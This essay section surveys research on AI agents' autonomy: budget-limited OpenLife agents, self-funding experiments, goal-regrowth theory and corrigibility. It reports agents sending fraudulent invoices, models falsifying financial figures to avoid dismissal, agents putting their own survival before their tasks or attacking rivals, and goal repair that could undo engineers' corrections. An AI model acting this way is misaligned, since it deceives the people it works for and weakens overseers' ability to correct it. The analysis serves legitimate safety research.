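*OpenLife* reports on six such agents, which a Japanese research team ran on the open internet starting in March 2026. Each call to a language model reduced an agent's budget, and the team treated an empty budget as death. A timer called the heartbeat woke each agent at intervals. The agent could save money by waiting, or try to earn some by publishing and selling its work online. The team did not direct the agents' daily behaviour, but it set up accounts, repaired failures and made technical changes that the agents requested.

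Waking an agent cost money even when it had nothing to do. The heartbeat interval was initially five minutes, and the first agent, sami, spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. At that interval an agent wakes 288 times a day, which would cost $14.40 at 5 cents per wake. The team lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

The agents had a fixed starting balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running before it ran out, so the team paid a basic income of $15 a day from 9 May. The agents were still running in mid-June, after about twelve weeks, only because of this subsidy. According to samiopenlife's *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (2026), a post on sami's own blog, sami had been active for 117 days by 14 July.

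On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. *OpenLife* describes this as the first income an agent earned outside any assigned task. Sami would have had to sell three copies a day to cover the allowance. An earlier blog post, samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, reports that sami had spent about $2,370 by day 75 and earned $50 from a software bot, about 2% of that spending. The two accounts agree only if the $50 came from an assigned task, which neither states. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), an article on groups of language-model agents, recommends checking agents' reports about themselves against other evidence.

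The agents adapted in other ways. Mass posting drew little response, so they turned to writing that only they could produce. After one agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender, the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. They also designed a way to move an encrypted copy of an agent to a new computer once the others had agreed that its old computer was dead.

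The team compared the agents' behaviour before and after changes to the system, but did not run controlled conditions. In the largest change, in late April, the team deleted instructions in the standard prompt that described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and forbade it to pursue self-preservation. The team instead described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. The share of spontaneous messages then rose steeply.

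This rise may have occurred only because the agents followed their new description, and the team accepts that it cannot separate the two explanations. The measure is also loose, because it counts a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, even if the heartbeat had just woken the agent. Testing whether scarcity mattered would have required agents with the same prompt and no budget.

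The team does not claim that its agents are operationally closed or autopoietic. It infers that language models are much better at solving problems people give them than at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. It also blames phone verification and other online sign-up checks, which are designed for human users.

### Earning enough to run

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding if

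E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue and C is the cost of running it over the same period, including model calls, cloud computing and failed attempts. Otherwise it depends on a sponsor, as OpenLife's agents did. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. In one of their examples, an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or roughly 10 cents a post before costs.

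The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and in 2025 the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Even a much higher score would not show that an agent could support itself, because the index supplies the projects and doesn't test whether an agent can find a client.

Agents do fairly well when someone gives them a business to run. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), language models ran simulated online businesses and avoided bankruptcy in 80 of the 90 runs.

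Earning money in the real economy has been harder. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled them. Almost all the agents spent most of their time asleep. Sleep at least preserved the budget for OpenLife's agents, but these agents had only three days to earn money.

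Three days is a short time to judge any business, but the costs are more informative. The agents used about $2,800 worth of model calls, or $133 per agent per day. They started with $2,100 in total, so they could not have paid for these calls themselves.

Other projects deliberately design agents that can run out of money. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes Automaton, an agent that must pay all its costs from a cryptocurrency wallet and can use any profit to fund a copy of itself. The article gives no figures for Automaton's earnings.

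newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports on iLands, a platform with about 80,000 active agents that go dormant when their credit runs out. In September 2026, one of them, Pip, emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for paid work, stating that it had about two and a half months left. Shevlin posted the email online. One user then offered Pip a $20 job, and another paid it $50 to describe what it is like to be an AI agent. These customers were probably paying partly for the novelty, which could not support 80,000 agents.

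Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a simulated grid where staying still used 1 unit of energy per step and moving used 2. Agents that ran out of energy disappeared. The prompts described the world and the possible actions but included no instruction to survive. When energy was scarce, agents sometimes put their own preservation before an assigned task or attacked competitors.

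This experiment is better evidence than OpenLife that scarcity affects behaviour, because the researchers could set the agents' energy. But language models learn from human writing, in which characters who are running out of food usually try to stay alive, so the agents may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) compares this experiment with five other artificial systems, several of which also tie survival to energy or health. In such simulations the designers write the rule that kills the agent, whereas OpenLife's agents had real running costs, which someone else paid.

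### What sami produces and what others maintain

Paying for a computer is different from producing one's own parts. The table lists sami's parts and separates those its activity produces from those it can only change or depend on.

| Part | What sami's activity produces | What sami can change | Who else maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | Nothing | Nothing | Anthropic, which trained the model |
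| Prompt | Files describing who sami is and how it should act | Those files | The researchers, who set the overall framing |
| Memory | Records of events and the links between them | Its contents | The researchers, who supply the software and storage |
| Tools | Some scripts and skills | Its own additions, and other tools by asking a person | Software developers and online services |
| Host and budget | A few dollars | How often it wakes and how fast it spends | The researchers and their suppliers |

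Sami comes closest to self-production in its prompt and memory. At the start of each session, software loads Sami's files into the model's input. The model's output feeds into its memory, which background processes use to revise the files. Sami therefore helps write the instructions for its next session. After about ten weeks, the main part of its memory contained 2,690 items joined by 10,210 links, which these processes kept adding to, pruning and reweighting.

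This loop meets a loose definition of operational closure, since the files and memories shape each other. It fails Rosen's stricter test of closure to efficient causation, because it relies heavily on a model that nothing in the loop produces.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, trained a model of about 1.2 million parameters to output a 1,791-byte program. Running the program trained a new set of weights on the program's own text, so that the new model could output it too. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 outputs were exact copies of the program, and every error was fatal.

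These models could only reproduce. When Hintze had a more capable model of 600 million parameters teach a successor, the teaching took billions of tokens (the short units of text that models process) and days of computing, and the successor acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that, for now, large models cannot feasibly reproduce by teaching. Even if they could, a model that trains a successor does not maintain itself, because its own weights do not change.

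Hintze also answers the objection that a language model cannot be self-sustaining if it depends on machines and code it did not make. Hintze replies that organisms depend on their surroundings too, and that viruses borrow almost all the machinery they need to reproduce. This is a good reply if the question is whether language models can replicate and evolve, but it is weaker support for constitutive autonomy, since a virus does not maintain itself either.

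The parts an agent can change also affect one another. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, took an agent whose self-description called for caution and rewrote it to favour quick, decisive answers. The agent then stored memories of users who preferred speed, after which Tallam restored the original description. Another language model scored how far the agent's answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was therefore

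(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Someone who checked only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal. The test was small, with five tasks and one family of models, and it did not establish what caused the lasting change. Stored user preferences might have made the agent more decisive even if nobody had edited its description, but Tallam did not test this.

### Do agents already revise their own goals?

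*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a theoretical article from BI Norwegian Business School, argues that agentic systems represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. It expresses this as

G(t + 1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ, E(t)).

G is the goal, S is what the system has observed, Δ is the gap between intended and actual results, and E contains constraints such as deadlines and safety rules. The function f computes the next goal from these four inputs. In the article's example, an agent sets out to survey research on agentic AI in finance but finds few papers, so it changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI in general, with a section on finance.

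Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) take the opposite view in *Bridging the Gap*. They write that current AI systems cannot generate, adjust or abandon goals, and that these systems' goals exist only as prompts, reward functions or task specifications supplied from outside.

This claim is too strong for agents that can write to their own memory. Nobody assigned sami a book of essays. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent that proposes and solves its own tasks and reuses what it stored in earlier runs. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues could reply that people designed that agent to invent tasks, but the agent has the ability regardless of where it came from.

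Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. They answer no to both for language models, which in their view imitate patterns in human writing and need external signals to evaluate their output.

Their answer about evaluation fits a bare model better than an agent. In OpenLife's agents, one process reviews what the agent did and what happened next, and another revises the file on how to act. These processes depend on outside signals, such as whether anyone replies to a post, but so does a bacterium when it senses sugar. Rafiee and Sutton also accept that an agent trained by reinforcement learning evaluates its behaviour through rewards that others define. The OpenLife team has not yet measured whether the revisions improve its agents' behaviour, so it is unclear how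 well the agents evaluate themselves.

The answer about standards is more convincing. The researchers decided that an agent should stop when its budget was empty, and they described it as artificial life. The agent's idea of a good essay came largely from human writing. Barandiaran and Almendros also deny in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that language models are autonomous agents.

### Plans, goals and stakes

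Both sides of this dispute could be right about the same agent, because "having its own goals" can mean at least four things. The survey agent can illustrate each one.

| | What it would mean for the survey agent |
|---|---|
| Revising a plan | It searches a second database for papers on finance |
| Revising a stored goal | It replaces the finance survey with a general one |
| Changing the process that produces goals | It rewrites its rule for choosing topics, so that novelty counts for more than what the client requested |
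| Having a stake in the outcome | It would be worse off if the survey failed |

Revising a plan and revising a stored goal are easy to confuse. Suppose dozens of papers on finance appeared the next day. If the agent went back to the finance survey, that was probably its goal all along, and the general survey was only a second-best plan. If it carried on with the general survey, the goal itself had changed. (The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a harsher test, which is to delete a goal and see whether it comes back.)

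The equation for revising goals keeps f fixed, so it describes a change in the goals but not in the process that produces them. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar distinction to separate weak from strong autonomy. A weakly autonomous system chooses its actions under goals that others have set, while a strongly autonomous one can also restructure the function it uses to evaluate its options, and so change its goals and values.

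OpenLife's agents come closer to structural autonomy than AERA, which could not edit its drives at all, but they do not fully have it. They can rewrite the files that guide what they pursue in later sessions, and so change part of the process that produces their goals, but they cannot alter the model that interprets those files. How much closer they come than AERA depends on whether the files determine what the agents do. In Tallam's experiment, the agent's behaviour no longer matched its restored self-description.

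Having a stake in an outcome is independent of all three kinds of revision. A bacterium cannot draft a new plan for finding sugar, but according to enactivists it has a stake in finding it. The survey agent can rewrite its goal, but it loses nothing if the survey fails.

It is also hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it has anything at stake. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models were told in a prompt that they would be dismissed if a simulated company kept losing money, and then had to report the company's results. In the third year of the simulation, three of them gave false figures in 40% to 60% of runs. They behaved as if they had something to lose, even though the dismissal existed only in the prompt.

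Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, contrasts such behavioural tests with architectural ones, which look at how a system works inside. On the architectural view that comes from autopoiesis, a system's goals are its own if they help to keep it alive. (Others argue that no algorithm can be an agent, which would exclude sami whatever its budget.)

Sami's stake is less fictional than a threat in a prompt, because an empty budget would stop it. But the weights and files would survive, and the researchers could start it again, as an iLands agent restarts when someone adds money. Sami is like the control centre of Britain's electricity grid in Nave's example, which would stop operating if it failed at its task but would still exist. The team also removed most of the pressure to earn by introducing the daily allowance, which sami received whether or not anyone bought its book.

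## Goals that return after damage

Anyone with access to sami's computer could delete a line from the files that guide what it pursues. Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* (July 2026) uses this kind of deletion to test whether a system really has a goal. After the tester removes the statement of the goal, the system "possesses" the goal if it forms an equivalent one that controls its behaviour as the old one did, but not if only the words come back.

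Suppose scientists tell a Mars rover to keep off ice because its wheels might contaminate the ice. A memory fault then erases this instruction from the rover's list of goals. If the rover has no other trace of the goal, it will drive straight across the next patch of ice. But it may also have records of past detours, low ratings for routes that cross ice, and a message thanking it for staying clear. It could infer the missing goal from these, add it back to the list and resume its detours.

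### Stored, stable and possessed goals

Goertzel distinguishes three increasingly strong ways of having a goal:

- A goal is stored if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system. Such a goal is easy to inspect and easy to delete.
- A goal is stable if constraints on the system's deliberate changes to itself keep those changes from drifting away from the goal.
- A goal is possessed if having it is an attractor of the system's own activity, so that the system recovers the goal after losing its explicit statement.

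He thinks most current AI systems only store their goals. A language model can pursue one prompt as readily as its opposite unless a guardrail prevents it, and engineers can give a reinforcement learner a new reward function without changing its network. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that a language model keeps to its task by frequently rereading the task's text and recomputing what to do next, so it would probably lose track if the text disappeared halfway through. But tendencies that come from training are in the model's weights, so a model trained to be honest may stay honest after someone deletes the word "honest" from its prompt.

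In *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, Han (2026) trained a small simulated agent made of spiking neurons to make a self-preserving choice, then removed its memory of specific events. The agent retained 96% of the learned behaviour, but the behaviour collapsed when Han reset the agent's slowly changing parameters. This suggests that the behaviour had been stored in those parameters all along, so it survived the deletion without having to regrow. A possessed goal would have to return after the system had lost part of what sustained it.

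Defining goals by attractors has caused problems before. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of the region from which it returns to an attractor. Heylighen had to restrict the idea to systems far from equilibrium to exclude balls that roll back to the bottom of a bowl. Barandiaran and Rama object that such an agent could never fail, but their objection does not apply to Goertzel's definition, because a system can return to a goal without achieving it. The rover could keep recovering its goal of avoiding ice and still drive onto ice every week.

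His definition does not depend on where a goal came from, so the rover could come to possess a goal that scientists gave it. But possessing that goal would not give the rover a stake in the outcome.

A program could pass the simplest version of the test by restoring the deleted line from a hidden backup. The goal would return with its old effect on behaviour, but few people would say that the rover had made the goal its own. Goertzel's fuller test also erases supporting memories and cuts the goal's links to action, so a backup of that one line would not be enough, though a system with enough backups of everything could still pass. A goal rebuilt from experience differs mainly in that it need not be an exact copy, as long as it does the same job.

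### Distance from secure possession

Goertzel imagines a dial that shows how far a system is from possessing its goal securely. At zero, the goal is fully connected to the system's memories and controls its behaviour. The reading rises as supporting memories go missing or the goal loses its influence. Possession requires two things of this distance:

1. The system's ordinary operation, such as thinking, remembering and tidying its memory, tends to lower the distance.
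2. Damage raises the distance only in proportion to how much damage there is, so a small injury cannot send the system far from its goal.

He calls these a drift condition and a lesion modulus. If D is the distance, one simple way to write them is

expected D after a cycle of ordinary operation ≤ c × D, with c < 1

D after damage ≤ D before damage + k × (size of damage)

where k is a constant. Mathematicians call a quantity that falls as a system settles a Lyapunov function. Goertzel states that possessing a goal is equivalent to having a distance of this general kind, and that the expected time to recovery can always serve as the distance.

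This makes possession measurable in principle. An experimenter would copy the system into a sandbox, damage the copy in controlled ways and record how long its goal took to return. Plotting recovery time against damage would give the goal's "regenerative depth", the amount and kinds of damage after which the system can still recover the goal. The experimenter could leave out some kinds of damage at first, then check whether the measured depth predicted their effects.

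Suppose the rover loses the statement of its goal along with some supporting memories. It recovers the goal within an hour after losing 10 memories, takes a day after losing 20, and never recovers it after losing 30. The goal's depth for this kind of damage is between 20 and 30 memories. The goal might be much less robust to damage that cuts its links to the route planner. Combining both kinds of damage into a single number would require deciding how many lost memories equal one cut link, and a different choice could change which of two goals counted as deeper.

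### Small changes that add up

A self-modifying system has to recover from its own changes as well as from damage. Suppose each repair cycle multiplies the distance by 0.8, and each change adds 1. With one cycle between changes, the distance just after each change is

1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95, 3.36, ...

These values approach 5, because a cycle reduces a distance of 5 to 4 and the next change brings it back to 5. The distance never exceeds 5, however many changes the system makes.

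With three cycles between changes, repair multiplies the distance by 0.8³ = 0.512. The distance just after a change then tends to 1 / (1 − 0.512), or about 2.05. If a distance of 5 were acceptable, the system could make larger changes, each adding at most about 2.44. Once repair is reliable, an individual change can move the system away from its goal, as long as the change stays within a limit that rises with the time allowed for recovery. Goertzel credits the general result mainly to an AI agent called Protomega.

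By contrast, repair that removes a fixed amount per cycle cannot stop drift when each round of change and damage adds more than that amount. Suppose repair removes 1 per cycle and each round adds 1.2. The distance after repair grows by 0.2 per round and reaches a limit of 10 after 50 rounds, while the distance just before repair first reaches 10 in round 45. No single round looks alarming because the increase is so small. If each round added only 0.9, repair would remove all of it every time.

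The fixed amount follows by definition if the distance is the expected number of cycles until recovery, because each undisturbed cycle then lowers it by one on average. Recovery then depends mainly on whether each round of change and damage adds more recovery time than the system gets before the next one.

Goertzel uses this comparison to answer the worry about gradual drift. Total drift stays below a fixed ceiling if repair between changes lowers the distance by more than the next round raises it; otherwise, the goal can disappear in a finite number of steps. Repair has to start removing more than each change adds before the distance gets too large, but not necessarily from the start. In the first example, it removes less until the distance approaches 5.

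### Why vetting and regrowth fail alone

Goertzel uses "gate" for the check on deliberate changes and "weave" for the web of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. He argues that neither is enough alone.

A gate examines only the changes that reach it, so it does nothing about corrupted storage, forgetting or quiet tampering. If such wear added 0.05 to the distance each day and nothing repaired it, the distance would reach 10 in 200 days, even if the gate never made a mistake. A weave can repair wear, but a single large modification could destroy it. For example, the rover might adopt a new memory format that its repair rules cannot read. Without a gate to block this change, the rover could lose both the goal and its means of recovering it.

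*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) describes a gate that a computer could apply. It accepts a modification only if performance on validation data improves by a set margin and the system's capacity, roughly the range of patterns it could learn, stays below a cap. This protects the system's ability to learn reliably. It would not detect that the rover's goals no longer included ice, unless the validation data tested for it.

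Goertzel's gate would instead compare a proposed change with the system's current ability to recover. Suppose the greatest acceptable distance is 6 and a change would add 2. The gate would allow the change at a distance of 3 but block it at 5. The rover could try again after enough repair.

The gate also has to protect the repair process. In Hyperon, the AI framework Goertzel's group is developing, processes compete for computing resources in an internal economy. An attacker could therefore weaken a goal indirectly, by keeping the system too busy to repair it. Goertzel proposes guaranteeing repair a minimum share of resources. He also wants every major redesign to include a map from the old structures to the new ones, as engineers provide when they change how a database stores its records.

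### The 2024 metagoals

The gate comes from earlier work on deliberate changes. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposed giving a system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. The simplest metagoal requires each change in the system's goals to be smaller than the previous one:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c < 1.

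G(t) is the set of goals at time t, N is a fixed interval and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If c is 0.8 and the goals change by 1 in the first interval, they must change by less than 0.8 in the second and less than 0.64 in the third. All the changes, including the first, add up to less than 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

This makes goals settle, but not necessarily where they started. With c at 0.99, the limit on total movement would be 100 times the first change, which might be enough to turn a cautious rover into a reckless one. The July post describes the earlier framework as reducing the system's distance from its intended goals, which is a stronger requirement than making successive changes smaller because it specifies where the goals should end up.

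In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure of difference can also change, by smaller and smaller amounts. Another metagoal, for "moderated goal evolution", lets goals keep changing but steers the amount of change towards a target. Goertzel also suggests combining the two, so that a system falls back on stability when it cannot manage moderate change safely. If survival or growth seemed impossible under either, the system could set both aside and modify itself more adventurously. Its designers would then lose these protections in an emergency, when they might most want them.

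Goertzel sketches his proofs without claiming full rigour and lists seven ways the argument might fail in practice. For example, the metagoal could have too little influence, random events could push goals apart faster than the metagoal pulls them together, or the measure of difference could miss something important. Even if the approach works, he expects random influences to keep the goals fluctuating slightly.

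The July post extends the framework to changes that a system does not choose. Goertzel regards stability and possession as essentially the same mathematical property applied to chosen and unchosen changes. He also thinks the extension improves the framework, because the two kinds of change are hard to separate in practice. For example, if a rover gradually stops consulting its records about ice while reorganising its memory, it is unclear whether it has changed its goal or forgotten it.

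AERA takes the opposite approach. Its architecture prevents it from rewriting its drives. Goertzel doubts this would work for systems at or above human level. He expects their adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, and thinks such a system could persuade or bribe others to change what it cannot change itself.

### From the design to a measurement

In the Hyperon design, each core value has its own region of a knowledge graph, a network of linked pieces of information. The region contains the value and everything the system could use to rebuild it, including the memories it was learned from and the value's links to decisions. Goertzel also specifies repair rules. If a value's statement is missing but the memories remain, the system derives the statement again. If the statement is there but no longer affects decisions, the system reconnects it. The distance is a running count of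 what is missing or disconnected.

Each repair lowers the count, so repair must eventually finish. But applying the rules in a different order might still produce different results. Suppose the rover has lost its goal about ice. It might conclude that it should never touch ice if it starts from its records of detours, but that it should avoid ice only near sampling sites if it starts from the scientists' message. Goertzel would check for such conflicts by examining every way the rules can overlap. If two repairs produced different values, he would conclude that the system never had one definite value and that the damage exposed this ambiguity.

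These rules make the design easier to test. But they weaken Goertzel's comparison with autopoiesis, because programmers decide which values get a region and write the rules that restore them. The design is closer to Dalek's repair of a missing channel from a description, although the rover's description would include its own experience.

Goertzel had not run the experiments when he published the post, but wrote that they "will be done soon". He thought a single agent with one monitored value would be enough for a first measurement. His candidates were OmegaClaw agents, which combine a language model with Hyperon's long-term memory. He thinks they can possess goals because the goals they pursue pervade their memory. But earlier in 2026, in an interview with Shapira titled *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he had said that OmegaClaw did not yet have a sophisticated goal system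 and that the agents occasionally disabled themselves by modifying their own code.

In August, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* described a much broader set of tests for these agents, but his team had not yet built it. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of regenerative depth for any system, so the claim that OmegaClaw agents have goals rests on their design and on Goertzel's impressions of them. He also told Shapira that his mathematics had convinced him that goals could remain stable in very capable systems, but that he could not prove this for early systems, which are less able to predict the effects of changing themselves. His earlier theory therefore covers these early systems least well, though they are the first he can test.

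A measurement would also need an outside check. Goertzel, in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, describes an OmegaClaw agent that recorded seven beliefs about itself as honestly as it could. Its own audit caught none of the inflated ones, and only a colleague's challenge exposed any. (Goertzel counts five inflated beliefs, while the agent later credited the colleague with catching two.) The agent kept information in separate compartments, none of which contained enough to reveal the problem. A system that calculated its own distance could likewise report zero because it had failed to look in the right place. The agent proposed regular audits across compartments, even when it suspected nothing.

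### When the change is a correction

Suppose the scientists later establish that the rover's wheels cannot contaminate the ice, and they want samples from it. An engineer deletes the line about avoiding ice. The repair process finds the line missing but the memories of detours intact, so it writes the line again. It cannot tell that the deletion was deliberate, because a memory fault could have left the same traces.

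In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They argue that capable agents have a reason by default to resist such interventions, because changing an agent's goals usually makes its current goals less likely to be achieved. For example, a rover whose goal was to protect ice could foresee that it would protect less ice if an engineer changed that goal.

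Regrowth obstructs correction in a different way, because the system needs no foresight or wish to resist. The rover could let the engineer delete the line and then restore it that night while tidying its memory. In a milder case, Tallam's agent kept some of its decisive style after its self-description was corrected. The better a system is at recovering a goal, the more an engineer has to change to remove it, so a goal's regenerative depth also indicates how hard it will be to correct.

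A reader commenting on Goertzel's post observed that the distance measures movement away from the current goal but not whether it is justified. Goertzel's gate has the same limitation, because it compares the size of a disruption with the system's ability to recover. It could block a large correction that everyone agreed was right and allow a small harmful change.

The conflict is sharpest in *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (2026), a speculative proposal to build goals into an AI system's architecture so that no malicious prompt could destroy them. Changing the goals would mean rebuilding the system. The proposal relies on these goals to prevent the system from harming people, but if designers specified them badly, the same protection would preserve the mistake. AERA's drives are easier to correct because its engineers can rewrite them and it has no process for restoring the old ones.

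Goertzel objects to goals changing by accident or without supervision, but in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* he expects people to continue revising the motives of the systems they build. Engineers could revise a goal by changing both its statement and everything that supports it. For the rover, they would add the new finding about its wheels, update the route ratings and mark the old detours as following an outdated instruction. The repair process would then support the new goal. They could first test the correction on a copy to see whether the old goal returned. But they would have to find everything from which the old goal could regrow, which would be difficult in a system that had reorganised its own memory for years.

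*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) suggests separating maintaining a goal from revising it. An inner process keeps the agent on its current goal. If the agent persistently fails to meet that goal, an outer process can reformulate it or ask a human overseer. This would help if the rover could not reach its destination without crossing ice. But if the rover were successfully avoiding ice and the scientists wanted something else, no failure would trigger the outer process, so people would also need a way to start a revision themselves.

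The most promising reply is to have the system maintain its own openness to correction. Each goal's region could include a rule that an authorised correction replaces the goal, along with records of past corrections and the reasons for them. When the line about ice disappeared, the repair process would first check for an authorised change. It would restore the line after a memory fault but leave it out after the engineer's deletion. If damage removed the rule, the system would rebuild that too.

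This fits what Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible system. They thought it should tolerate or assist correction and not deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair its safety measures, or at least report that they are broken, and when it modifies itself, it should preserve its programmers' ability to correct it. The last two requirements are forms of maintenance, so regrowth could support corrigibility as well as obstruct it.

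Goertzel's sandbox could test such a design. In one copy of the rover, a simulated fault would delete the line about ice, and in another, an authorised engineer would delete it. The line should return only in the first copy. A third copy would lose the rule about authorised corrections, and that rule should return.

Even if a system could restore its goals, its designers would still have to decide which goals it should restore first and who may correct it. Another reader of Goertzel's post pointed out that repairing one value may damage others, especially when resources are limited. If the rover restored its aversion to ice before its openness to correction, it might reject the engineer's next instruction. It might also accept commands from an attacker with a stolen password and reject those from a new team of scientists. If the designers made a mistake in the rule for who may correct the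 system, a system that was very good at repairing that rule would keep restoring the mistake, and might refuse help from the people trying to fix it.

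## Whether a computer program can be constitutively autonomous

A rover that could restore all its goals after damage would still run on circuits it did not make. Constitutive autonomy requires a system to produce and maintain itself, and many biologists and philosophers believe that nothing running on a computer could do so. They argue that programs do not build their own hardware and have nothing to lose, that computation cannot capture the organisation of living things, and that a simulated process produces nothing real.

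"Program" can refer to a stored text, a process running on a computer or, loosely, a machine that the process controls. A stored text does nothing, so the dispute concerns running programs and the machines they control. An argument that a running program cannot be constitutively autonomous may not apply to the machine it controls.

### Who builds the body?

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that an AI system could not be a true agent, partly because it could not maintain itself or generate its own hardware, which people design. They also think that life depends on its particular materials. A hammer can be made of any material that lets it hammer, but an organism's functions are inseparable from its DNA, proteins and membranes. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, draws a similar contrast between computers, which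 separate software from hardware as far as possible, and organisms, which integrate the two.

People make today's hardware, but this does not show that no machine could make its own. The point about materials is stronger, but it concerns the organisms we know. Maturana and Varela thought many materials could realise the same organisation. Soto and Sonnenschein add that organisms always come from earlier organisms. This can't be a requirement for autonomy, since the first organism did not come from an earlier one.

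The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, replies to such arguments with an imaginary robot. He was answering people who deny that AI could be conscious because AI systems do not produce themselves. He doubts that consciousness requires self-production, and his robot might maintain itself without experiencing anything. He builds it up in steps:

1. The robot runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power.
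2. When it detects a fault in a part, such as its upper left leg, it orders a replacement. It scans the delivered part and installs it only if it is compatible.
3. If one of its three processors fails, the robot ejects it and runs on the other two until a new one arrives.
4. A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings. Sensors detect light coming through cracks, and the robot replaces the damaged pieces.
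5. Some deliveries contain fakes that would ruin the robot, so it has to recognise and reject them.

Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building this robot with standard engineering, and he calls it minimally autopoietic. It meets much of the definition. It maintains a boundary, and the parts that inspect and install other parts are also replaceable. It is somewhat precarious too, although after a power failure its modules would be undamaged and someone could reassemble them.

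But an autopoietic system has to produce its components, and this robot has them delivered. Schwitzgebel writes that the robot generates them "in a sense", so it meets this part of the definition only by stipulation. He defends the phrase by noting that people also need vitamins and amino acids they cannot make, and sometimes order them online. This reply has some force, because many vitamins help enzymes to work, so people take in part of the machinery that makes their components as well as raw materials. Still, the robot receives a finished leg, whereas a person's cells build the enzymes that the vitamins help.

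Schwitzgebel also suggests that the leg could arrive in three pieces for the robot to join. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, follow Hofmeyr in dividing self-manufacture into fabricating components and assembling them into a working whole. Joining the three pieces is only assembly. The robot comes closest to fabrication in another variant, where acid keeps eating away its shell and tiny tubes cover the damage with lacquer from a refillable bag. There it renews its boundary from raw material, but it doesn't make the tubes or the bag.

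He thinks one could argue that his desktop computer is already autopoietic because it corrects errors, repels viruses and sometimes prompts him to install new parts. Alternatively, one could treat its pattern of electrical activity as the system and its hardware as the environment. If this were enough, the term would cover almost any well-maintained computer and no longer identify what is unusual about cells.

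His suggestion that several robots could form a self-maintaining group is more promising. If the group also mined its own ore and made its own processors, the argument about hardware would no longer apply. The self-producing system would then be the whole group, including its factories, and each program would be one component of it, as DNA is a component of a cell. This supports the possibility of autonomous machines more than the possibility of autonomous programs.

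A reader's comment on Schwitzgebel's post describes a subtler objection. If part of a system's function is to build things of its own kind, a version made of different materials would build things of a different kind, so it would not have the same function. The reader replies that this version could still produce itself in its own way. The objection therefore counts against moving one organism's self-production into a machine, but not against a machine having its own form of self-production.

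### Can a program have anything to lose?

Even a robot that made all its own parts might have nothing at stake if its owners kept a backup of everything. Jaeger and colleagues trace motivation to fragility and mortality. In their view, a system that cannot perish, or at least suffer damage, has no reason to act, which is why something outside an algorithm has to start it.

People can pause, copy and restore a program. The ability to be paused is weak evidence against constitutive autonomy, because frozen microbes also stop and start again. The ability to be copied isn't decisive either, because a bacterium divides into two nearly identical cells that can each still starve. Even if a laboratory could duplicate a bacterium atom by atom, the original would still need sugar.

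Restoration is a more serious problem. If an owner restores a crashed program from a backup, whatever makes it that program has survived without the program doing anything. One could reply that the restored program is a new process and that the old one has ended. A running program would then be able to end permanently, as a bacterium can, but most programs do little to prevent this and rely on the operating system and the owner to keep them running.

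Nivel and Thórisson substitute mission failure for death. A rover that finds no interesting rocks has failed by a standard that applies to it and can change its plans in response, but it remains intact. Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge the success of the system's actions, and for an assigned mission the creator sets the standard.

Engineers could make a rover's survival depend on its success by cutting off its power when it fails, much as an empty budget counted as death in OpenLife. But that dependence would last only as long as the engineers kept the rule. Mission failure gives a machine something to adapt to, which is useful for structural autonomy, but it does not make the machine's existence depend on its own activity, as constitutive autonomy requires.

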